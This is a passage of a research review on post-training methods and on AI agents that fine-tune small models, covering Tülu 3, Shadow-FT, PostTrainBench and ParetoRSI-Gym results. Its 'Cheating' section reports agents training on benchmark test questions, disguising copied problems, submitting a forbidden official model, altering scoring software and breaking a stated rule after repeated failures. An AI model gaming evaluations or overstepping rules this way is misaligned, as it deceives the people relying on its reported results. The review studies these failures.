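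Tülu 3 offers some of the best public evidence because the Allen Institute for AI released a separate version of the model after each stage of post-training: SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Lambert reports that the DPO stage, which used about a million pairs of answers, made the model much chattier and improved its skills. The last stage used only about 10,000 prompts and mainly improved core skills such as mathematics. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the last stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Some runs scored even higher on those tests but tended to do worse on others.

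Even a clear gain can be hard to interpret. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) examines a later version, Tülu 3.1, on competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of training with verifiable rewards, the model did better than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. The training had apparently made good answers more likely on problems the model could already solve sometimes, and rarer solutions less likely. This helps a novice, who won't make 256 attempts, but it isn't quite the same as the model learning new mathematics.

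The stages also affect one another, so they shouldn't be treated as separate contributions that add up to the finished model. Tülu 3's last stage started from a model that had already had DPO, so the gain from that stage doesn't show what verifiable rewards would have done alone. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks how habits that Tülu 3 picked up during SFT changed over the two later stages. Some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

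Studies that add a single training stage report widely varying results. *TriPhysBench* (2026) applied DPO after SFT to models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and tested them on 110 questions about physical reasoning. DPO raised correctness by 0.033, 0.012 and 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those gains equal about four, one and ten questions, so the smallest could easily be chance. DPO is also a different method from RLHF, though related.

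Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a model on diagnosing failed training runs, a skill that a fine-tuning helper badly needs. They wrote 1,877 artificial cases and used a program to grade the model's answers. On the harder cases, SFT on 1,200 worked examples raised the average score from 31.1 to 78.5 out of 100. Adding 60 steps of GRPO raised it by only another 0.22 points, and the margin of error included zero. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, GRPO added 0.33 points, just distinguishable from zero.

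A likely reason, according to Sagtani and Garg, is that GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same question, and the model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt. The experiment was small, used artificial cases, and included no human feedback. Still, it shows that a model can learn much of this skill from examples alone, so a helper's ability to diagnose a failed run is not in itself evidence for RLHF.

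Outsiders can't measure how much each training stage contributes to the strongest helpers. Lambert notes that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training and that their developers have not published the full details. Tülu 3's three released versions could be compared directly on fine-tuning jobs, but a model of 8 or even 70 billion parameters might fail most of the jobs at every stage. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a large benefit from post-training as a whole and a benefit from RLHF in conversation, but RLHF's share of an agent's technical skill remains unknown.

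### Instruct models as starting points

RLHF might also matter because of how it changes the model being fine-tuned, and older research suggests that earlier tuning helps. *Where to start?* (Choshen, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) builds on the finding that an already fine-tuned model can be a better starting point than a plain one. It reports that, on English classification tasks, this benefit depended less than people had thought on a close match between the old task and the new one. *LawInstruct* (2024) reports a similar advantage in legal work. It compares T5, an older Google model, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, at four sizes. After further training on legal instructions, Flan-T5 did better at the three larger sizes, while the difference at the smallest was not significant. However, Flan-T5 was instruction-tuned without RLHF.

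With newer models, the advantage of starting from an instruct model often depends on what its post-training taught. In *Intern-S1* (2025), a paper about a model for scientific work, base and instruct models gave similar results as starting points, but the instruct model did better where post-training had added a useful skill, apparently programming in this case. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026), instruct models learned faster at first, but most of their lead over base models disappeared with further training.

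Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, make the strongest case that instruct models are hard to tune. They trained a range of instruct models on 2,000 high-quality examples of general instructions and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Many of the models got worse. The researchers then trained the base version of each model on the same examples, and added the resulting changes to the instruct model's weights:

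new instruct weights = old instruct weights + (tuned base weights − old base weights)

If training moves a weight in the base model from 0.50 to 0.53, for example, and the same weight in the instruct model is 0.51, the instruct model's new value is 0.54. The method relies on the two versions being very similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum of the differences between their weights is only 1.6% of the sum of the weights' sizes. The table gives average scores, combining LoRA and full fine-tuning, for seven of the 13 models that Wu and colleagues tested this way.

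| Instruct model | Before tuning | Tuned directly | With the base model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi 6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Wu and colleagues' method beat direct tuning on 11 of the 13 models, losing on Falcon 3 10B and Yi 6B, so their claim that it does so consistently is nearly true. Their broader claim that direct tuning fails has weaker support. Direct tuning lowered the average for seven models and raised it for six, and several of these changes were tiny.

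The results also depend on the choice of data and tests. A recent instruct model has already had a great deal of training on general instructions, so another 2,000 examples add little and may degrade what it has already learned. The clinic's letters differ because the model hasn't been trained on the house style. In another experiment, closer to the clinic's case, Wu and colleagues used 10,000 questions about charts to train instruct models that can read images, and direct tuning worked very well. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's score rose from 22.1 to 74.4, slightly above the 74.1 from the grafting method. Some of this gain may come from learning the test's answer format, but format is also much of what the clinic wants to teach.

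Wu and colleagues also looked at why direct tuning can go wrong. When they began training Qwen 3 8B, the instruct model's error on the examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its first updates were more than three times as large. They attribute this to the instruct model's earlier training resisting the new material. A simpler possible explanation is that post-training makes a model strongly favor certain wording, so its error is larger on examples in any other style. In either case, large updates could harm a model that was already good at the task.

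### Before and after the preference stage

None of these comparisons of base and instruct models isolates the effect of RLHF. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) comes much closer by fine-tuning each released stage of Tülu 3 to act as a reward model.

Post-training as a whole made Tülu 3 a better starting point than its base model. But the version trained only through SFT did best, and the later stages, DPO and verifiable rewards, lowered the results in every category. SFT improved the reasoning result by about 8.5%, and the later stages reversed most of that gain, which was surprising because verifiable rewards are supposed to strengthen reasoning.

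The closest thing to a direct test suggests that preference training makes a model slightly harder to adapt. But the test covers only one model family and one unusual task, and it uses DPO instead of RLHF. The result could also be different for a model that has to write letters rather than score them.

The preference stage also seems to make little difference to how well further preference training works. Wu and colleagues applied DPO to the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B using 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, and the average score stayed close to 54.8. Training the base version and transferring the changes gave 55.4 at best.

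### Training that leaves a model fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether more training alone makes a model harder to tune. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its initial training. They fine-tuned each version on the same instructions and searched for the best learning rate each time. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was about 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Before fine-tuning, it had been the better of the two.

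To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models themselves and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. When fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, models with longer initial training also lost more of their earlier knowledge. A lower rate reduced the damage but could also stop the model from learning the new task properly.

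Springer and colleagues studied initial training and left reinforcement learning to future work, so their research isn't evidence that RLHF makes models fragile. The problem also didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because that model is larger. A common rule of thumb puts the efficient amount of training at 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or 125 times that amount, while the 7-billion-parameter model had reached only about 21 times. Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, is at about 94 times. If the threshold scales in this way, which nobody has established, popular small models may be getting close to it.

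A novice who reuses a learning rate that suited an older model risks setting it too high for a newer one of the same size.

### Drifting back towards the base model

Fine-tuning can also undo the developer's post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this with an analogy to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiffer spring stretches less. Here, the stiffness of each spring is the amount of data in one stage of training, and the stretch is how far the model moves away from that data:

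amount of data × movement away from it ≈ the same for each stage

Ji and colleagues treat language models as a way of compressing text and derive a rule for how further tuning changes them. If the initial training used a thousand times as much data as post-training, a small amount of further tuning should move the model about a thousand times further from its post-training than from its initial training. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as if it had learned everything at once, whereas developers train in stages. The rule is therefore more useful as a reason to expect drift than as a way to calculate it.

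They tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they saved a model at three points during SFT, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the two directions used different texts and the earlier version's outputs may have been easier to predict.

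The other experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training were safer at first but quickly lost that advantage and ended up less safe than models with less safety training. The same happened when the experiment used positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

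All this training was SFT, so the experiment doesn't show that behaviour learned through RLHF is equally easy to lose. The clinic also doesn't intend to train its model on unsafe answers, but harmless data can cause damage too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that small instruct models became less safe after tuning on 14,624 ordinary instructions with all safety-related questions removed.

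Drift matters if the clinic relies on behaviour that its letters don't demonstrate. For example, an instruct model might point out that the table omits the patient's decision. Training on the letters could well remove that behaviour, and the clinic would miss the loss if it only checked whether the style score had improved.

### When a novice should start from an instruct model

Someone with only a few hundred or a thousand examples should usually start from an instruct model. It can already respond to a request and stop when it's done, while a base model has to learn both from the same small dataset. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small base models had more trouble learning from long worked solutions than small instruct models did. A novice can also prompt an instruct model before spending anything on training, which gives them a useful baseline.

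Comparing the base and instruct versions of a model, with and without tuning, can show that training isn't worthwhile. Wu and colleagues tuned both versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 medical examples and gave them five medical tests. The base model's average score rose from 29.5 to 30.1, while the instruct model's fell from 32.2 to 31.4. The instruct model still had the higher average after tuning, but it did better without tuning. The result is not clear-cut, since the tuned base model beat the tuned instruct model on three of the five tests, and a model this small does little better than guessing on some of them.

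A base model makes more sense when someone has thousands of examples of one fixed kind of document and doesn't need the model to do anything else. Erlangen's letters fit that description, since a model could learn from them alone how a letter begins and ends. None of these experiments shows how many examples are needed before a base model becomes the better choice.

A middle way is grafting, which takes the changes that post-training made to one model's weights and adds them to another's. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues grafted the changes from Llama 3.0 8B onto the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model was better than Llama 3.1's own instruct version at following precise instructions and at programming. *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead* uses the same kind of arithmetic to restore instruction-following after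 a model has trained on specialist text. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, so an agent could easily do it, but a novice would have to know that it was possible. It also requires a matching base model, which Qwen's developers haven't released for Qwen3-32B.

Anyone who tunes an instruct model directly should try the same set of ordinary requests before and after training. For the clinic, these should include tables with missing information. Training with LoRA can still damage the model. When Wu and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 4B, LoRA lowered its programming score from 66.4 to 59.6, while full fine-tuning left it unchanged. They used a rank of 128, and in a separate test on a smaller model, higher ranks did more harm.

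Trying both starting points takes little time when the dataset is small. At the speed of Erlangen's final run, 1,500 training steps would take about six hours. A clinic with 500 letters could set aside 50 for testing, train both versions on the rest over a weekend, and have its physicians compare the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

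## Tests of agents that fine-tune models alone

When an agent works alone, any success is due to the AI, not its user. METR ran an early test of this kind, *RE-Bench*, in 2024. It set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, two of which involved fine-tuning. One was to speed up a fine-tuning script, and the other was to use reinforcement learning to train a small GPT-2 model to answer questions. METR also recruited 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

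With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test code much faster than people, but people made better use of extra time. Those agents are long out of date. METR also gave everyone a working solution to improve on, which the clinic wouldn't have.

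### How PostTrainBench works

*PostTrainBench*, published in March 2026, gives the agent much less to start with. The agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, but no starter code, training data or settings. Four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) are each paired with seven benchmarks, making 28 jobs. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each job and most of the others once. The agents mostly used their developers' own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

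The instructions name the model and the benchmark, tell the agent where to save its best version, and forbid it to ask anyone for feedback. The agent may run the scoring script as it works to check the model's progress. It may not train on the benchmark's questions or answers, change the scoring script, or tune or submit any other model, including the official instruct version of the one it was given. Afterwards, a judge agent running GPT-5.1 Codex reads the code from the run. If it finds forbidden data or a forbidden model, the run gets the untrained base model's score.

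The table shows the average scores, in percent, of the four base models and their official instruct versions, along with each benchmark's weight in the overall score.

| Benchmark | Task | Base | Official instruct | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1.7 | 29.2 | 22.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 8.5 | 36.2 | 22.5% |
| HealthBench-Easy | conversations about health | 9.5 | 43.3 | 18.4% |
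| HumanEval | short Python functions | 12.8 | 71.5 | 10.6% |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic problems | 20.4 | 87.0 | 9.4% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | creative writing | 1.3 | 70.2 | 9.0% |
| BFCL | function calling | 1.5 | 85.0 | 7.5% |

Function calling means turning a request into a command that another program can run, with every value correct. GPT-5-mini grades answers on the writing and health benchmarks, and the other benchmarks have definite right answers.

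The weights come from the gap between the official and base scores:

weight = (1 / gap) / (sum of 1 / gap over the seven benchmarks)

The gap is 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 points on BFCL, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL. Closing the whole gap on any benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score (27.5 × 0.2265 for AIME, 83.5 × 0.0746 for BFCL). An agent that matched the official models on function calling and changed nothing else would therefore raise its overall score from 7.5% to 13.7%.

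The base scores are so low partly because of the test's setup. The scoring script uses the chat format that an instruct model expects and gives worked examples only on GSM8K, so base models often reply in the wrong form. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the base models average 8.5%. The researchers kept the format fixed so that agents could improve the score only through training, but teaching a model to reply with a letter also raises its science score.

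### One run from start to finish

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent made a seven-item to-do list, checked the clock and the graphics card, and tested the base model on 20 problems. The base model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. The script filtered out any example that defined one of more than 70 functions named in HumanEval, to avoid training on the test.

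The agent planned its first attempt badly. It started two passes over 203,178 examples, and after 5 hours and 43 minutes the run was 38% complete and needed nine more hours. The run timed out, and with just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and made a single pass.

That worked, but the scoring script then failed to load the model because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a configuration file for them, so it downloaded the file. The score was now 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%, and saved the result.

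The run took 104 turns over 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees. Renting the graphics card would cost another $23 to $28 at the researchers' rate of $2.50 to $3 an hour. Among the other agents, Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in API fees, apparently for all 28 jobs, or roughly $21 to $27 per job, while GPT-5.2 cost under $35 for the same jobs.

An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few hundred steps before committing most of the day to one run. But the agent noticed the problem, understood it and recovered without help. A novice following a tutorial might have got stuck at the missing file, since the error message includes the file's name but not the reason a text task would need it. In this test, Opus 4.5 made most of the technical decisions on the clinic's list.

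### The first results

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the March paper, with 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. The untrained base models scored 7.5% and the official instruct models 51.1%.

Several agents produced no improvement. Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly below the untrained models, and GLM 4.7 matched them. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped within three hours without producing a usable model. A novice in early 2026 could have tripled the score or wasted their money, depending on which agent they chose.

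Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's instruct version, and an agent took SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84%. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* presents the Gemma result as agents outperforming human-designed training. The agent did outperform Google on this one score, but it had to teach only a single skill, while Google was training a general assistant.

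The 89% was also far from typical, even for the same agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling across the four base models, partly because the judge reset several of its runs for cheating. The third win is weaker still. An agent took Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the official version. With 448 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance, especially when it is the best of many attempts.

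Extra time helped up to a point. With one hour, agents reached about 10–12%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, but Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five. When the researchers allowed 20 hours, the agents often stopped before using ten, so the researchers gave up on the experiment. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. Agents using the same scaffold tended to score higher when they ran for longer, so a person with no knowledge of machine learning might improve the result just by telling an agent to keep going.

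### Agents mostly choose supervised fine-tuning

The agents could use any training method, but all relied mainly on SFT. None used PPO, and one tried DPO once. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after SFT and with verifiable rewards. Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, hardly needed GRPO. It used the method on 3% of its jobs and scored 23.2%, while Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its jobs and scored 16.4%. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that GRPO was useless.

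The agents differed more in how many weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two-thirds of its jobs, and Kimi K2.5 used QLoRA in more than half of its scripts. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script, and sometimes more.

RLHF may have helped make these agents usable, but they rarely use it or similar methods to train other models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) suits a ten-hour limit, and the internet has many examples of it. The Erlangen team also used SFT for its letters, so the agents' limited use of RLHF and similar methods matters less to the clinic than to someone trying to build a strong mathematical reasoner.

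### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The best score for a general-purpose agent more than tripled in ten months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% by March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results from the benchmark's public leaderboard: 28.56% for Opus 4.7, 32.90% for Opus 4.8 and 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

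Companies other than the two leading American ones also made progress. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 31.96%, up from 10.3% for its predecessor K2.5 in the March paper, though the two used different scaffolds. The highest score in *TrainExplorer* is 39.02%, for the paper's own specialised system built around GLM-5.2.

The list of general agents leaves out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore covers models only up to about the middle of 2026 and may understate what the best agents can now do.

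### Why one model can have two scores

Published scores for the same model can differ by several points. Opus 4.8, for example, has scores of 32.90% and 37.23%. The higher score would change the order at the top by putting it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One possible reason is that the *PostTrainBench* leaderboard labels some runs "reprompted", which suggests that those agents received another prompt after the first. Agents often stop with hours left, so another prompt could raise a score considerably. If one table used the ordinary run and another used the reprompted one, both would be correct.

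An agent's score also depends on its scaffold and reasoning setting. In the March paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% at high, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium.

Old results can change too. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in the March paper, but *TrainExplorer* lists it at 19.00%, a figure it says it copied from the public results. Nearly all of that drop comes from lower scores on function calling and health. The function-calling score could have fallen because some runs were later judged to have cheated, and the health score because of new grading, but neither source gives a reason. The March paper also gives two scores for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in the same scaffold, 20.2% in one place and 19.7% in another.

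Scores also vary between runs of the same agent. Over three runs, Opus 4.5 had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, slightly more than the difference between the two figures for Opus 4.8. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also takes its figures from the public leaderboard, so matching figures in different tables usually come from the same measurement and don't confirm it.

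### How much of the gap agents close

A natural way to read these scores is as a share of the distance between the base models and the official instruct models:

share closed = (agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score)

For Opus 4.6 that is 15.7 / 43.6, or 36%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is 28.7 / 43.6, or 66%. This figure equals the plain average of the shares closed on the seven benchmarks, because closing the gap on any one of them adds the same 6.2 points.

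But some of this gap has little to do with ability. On GPQA, a model that learned only to answer with one of the four letters at random would rise from 8.5% to 25%, closing 60% of the gap. The researchers expected agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and use the right format.

The few-shot baseline is a fairer starting point. It uses the same base models without the chat format and adds some worked examples to the prompt. This raises the average from 7.5% to 18.1% with no training, which closes 24% of the original gap. The last column below uses this score as the starting point.

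| Agent | Score | Gap closed from 7.5% | Gap closed from 18.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% | 55% |

Until early 2026, most agents spent hours training models that did worse on average than the untrained versions with a better prompt. Even Opus 4.6's lead came from a single benchmark, as the individual scores show.

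| Benchmark | Base, few-shot | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Original gap closed by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 21% |
| GPQA | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 78% |
| HealthBench-Easy | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 53% |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 87% |
| GSM8K | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 74% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 36% |
| BFCL | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 111% |

Opus 4.6 was 5.1 points ahead of the few-shot baseline overall. Function calling alone added 5.5 points, and on the other six benchmarks combined, Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of the baseline on all seven benchmarks. Without function calling, it still closed about 42% of the gap between the few-shot baseline and the official models, so its progress can't be explained by one easy skill or by format alone.

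The agents have made the least progress on competition mathematics, which probably needs long training on difficult reasoning, and on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Writing and health advice are the closest of the seven tasks to the clinic's letters, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed about a third of the gap in writing and about half of the gap in health advice. The clinic has the advantage of already owning thousands of examples of exactly what it wants, while the agents had to find or write their own.

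The official models are also a strange target for practical work because they are free to download. On six of the seven benchmarks, a novice would get a better small model on average by downloading the official version than by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to train the base version for ten hours. The rules forbid using the official version because the benchmark measures skill at post-training, but a non-expert can start from any available model. The test doesn't show whether an agent could improve a good instruct model on one new task, which is what many non-experts want.

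### Cheating

In an audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only audited agent with no flagged cases.

The researchers describe four kinds of contamination:

1. Loading the test as training data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code saying that this was meant to overfit.
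2. Copying test questions into a script as if they were new examples. Opus 4.6 did this with HumanEval problems, and in one case added "_custom" to the function names while leaving the problems otherwise the same.
3. Writing training data to fit the test. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote data to match.
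4. Using a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test. This is the hardest kind to detect, and an agent could easily do it by accident.

In one case, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruct version of Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts to train the model itself, and noted the substitution in the script. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude had made a similar substitution, and a Codex agent had altered the scoring software to inflate its results.

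Some of the 23 cases look deliberate, but others may not be. The earlier problems with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which cheated on function calling with three of the four base models, may not all have been deliberate either. The function-calling benchmark's questions are on Hugging Face in a file labelled "train", and the agent often failed to identify them as the test. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI key to write training data, but did so four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's limited working memory by then.

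Cheating has probably lowered the published scores, because runs flagged by the judge are reset to the base score. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag refers to a different run, two-thirds of those runs were reset, which would explain why Opus 4.6 got 24.7% on that benchmark and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 got 42.4%. Cheating that the judge missed could also have raised scores. The judge is a language model that can make mistakes, and contamination through public datasets is easy to miss. The size of either error is unknown.

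An agent working for the clinic could take the same shortcuts, and no judge would check its work. Suppose a physician sets aside 50 letters for testing but leaves them in the same folder as the rest. The agent might train on them, perhaps unintentionally, and then report an excellent score that doesn't show how well the model will handle new letters. A novice can prevent this without technical skill by keeping the test letters where the agent can't reach them until training is over, but has to know that this matters.

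The rules also allow agents to score their models on the benchmark itself while they work, then keep the best version. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because even an agent that trains on no forbidden data can end up choosing settings that happen to suit those particular questions.

### Whether a gain in one domain costs another

*PostTrainBench* scores each job on only one benchmark, so it wouldn't show whether a model trained for function calling had become worse at everything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ParetoRSI-Gym* by asking agents to improve one model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once.

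The agent works in five rounds. In each one, it searches Hugging Face for data, selects up to 40,000 examples, and chooses settings such as the learning rate and the LoRA rank. A fixed program then trains the model with SFT and returns the model's answers and its scores in all five domains. In the next round, the agent can continue from the latest version, go back to an earlier one, or start again from the base model.

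The reported results come from questions the agent never sees, and the software rejects training examples that overlap with any test. This is better than scoring an agent on the benchmark it was working towards, but it isn't a very demanding test of general ability. In four of the domains, the hidden questions come from the same collection as the visible ones, and only programming uses a different benchmark.

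The strongest agent was Claude Code with Opus 5. The table shows how many points each model had gained or lost after five rounds, averaged over three repetitions.

| Base model | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |

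Opus 5's average gain was one point, or 2.3 points counting only the version of each model that did best on the visible tests. By that second measure, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points and a third system running a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. Most of Opus 5's success came from Ministral, and part of that came from learning the answer format. The untrained Ministral often failed to end its answer to a medical question with the letter of an option, so it could gain points without learning any medicine.

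These gains are tiny compared with those on *PostTrainBench*, even though the agents are as new or newer. The tasks differ, since these agents had about half an hour and a few dollars per round, could use only SFT, and had to train one model for five domains. But the starting scores probably explain much of the gap. Qwen3-4B began at 65% in both mathematics and programming, so it could already answer in a usable form, and agents improve such models much less.

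Mathematics scores fell in all nine combinations of agent and base model. With the DeepSeek system, Olmo was at least 16 points below its starting score after every round. Single rounds can suggest that improving medicine and programming made mathematics worse, but they don't establish it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's first round raised Olmo's programming score by 10.4 points on the visible tests and lowered its mathematics score by 23.8, but the agent then abandoned that version and started again from the base model.

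However, Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which Opus 5 reversed such a loss. Olmo's mathematics score fell by 20.1 points in the first round and rose above its starting value in the second. Both rounds trained the same base model with the same settings, so the difference must have come mainly from the data. Wang and colleagues link the problem to the agents' preference for datasets with short answers, which presumably taught the model to skip the steps it needs to solve hard problems. The loss in mathematics was therefore at least partly avoidable. Measuring a true trade-off would require training the same model on the medical data alone and checking whether its mathematics still declined.

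More rounds didn't reliably help. In seven of the nine combinations of model and agent, the version with the best visible scores came before the last round. Of the 45 pairings of a combination with a domain, 24 scored lower at the end than in that best round. The best round was also rarely the best for a given domain. In 43 of the 45 pairings, some other round scored higher, by two points on average. A clinic that only wants good letters can accept a model that has become worse at algebra. If it also wants the model to check drug doses, it needs a separate test for that, and it should keep every version instead of only the last.

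In 49 of the 50 rounds for which Wang and colleagues have logs, the agent never opened a full training example when choosing its data. It selected tens of thousands of examples using only short previews, descriptions and statistics. Each agent also tended to return to the same datasets whichever model it was training. A physician who read 50 of the clinic's letters before training began, a check these agents almost never made, might notice gaps such as the missing decisions in Erlangen's tables.

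## Experiments on how much guidance helps

Someone with fine-tuning experience could write down a procedure, build tools for the steps that often go wrong, and give both to a clinic's agent, so the clinic wouldn't have to rely on what the agent already knows. If that works, one expert's effort could serve thousands of novices. Several teams tested the idea in 2026, mostly on the 28 jobs of PostTrainBench, and their results varied a good deal with the kind of help the agent got.

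### The same model in different scaffolds

Every agent already gets some help from its scaffold, which runs commands and compresses the history when a session outgrows the model's context window. *PostTrainBench* compares three models in their developers' scaffolds and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's scores differed most, at 19.7% in Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% in Google's scaffold and 14.9% in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both, with 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode.

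The OpenCode figures come from single runs. Codex Max's 12-point gap is nearly five times the standard deviation of its runs in Codex CLI, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's gap of about three points could be due to chance.

Choosing a scaffold takes no expertise, since it only means installing a different program. But a novice who ran Codex Max in OpenCode would have paid for hours of training and got almost nothing, with no obvious sign that the scaffold was the cause. A good scaffold also isn't enough if the model is weak. Qwen3 Max ran in Claude Code and did no better than the untrained models.

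### Written instructions

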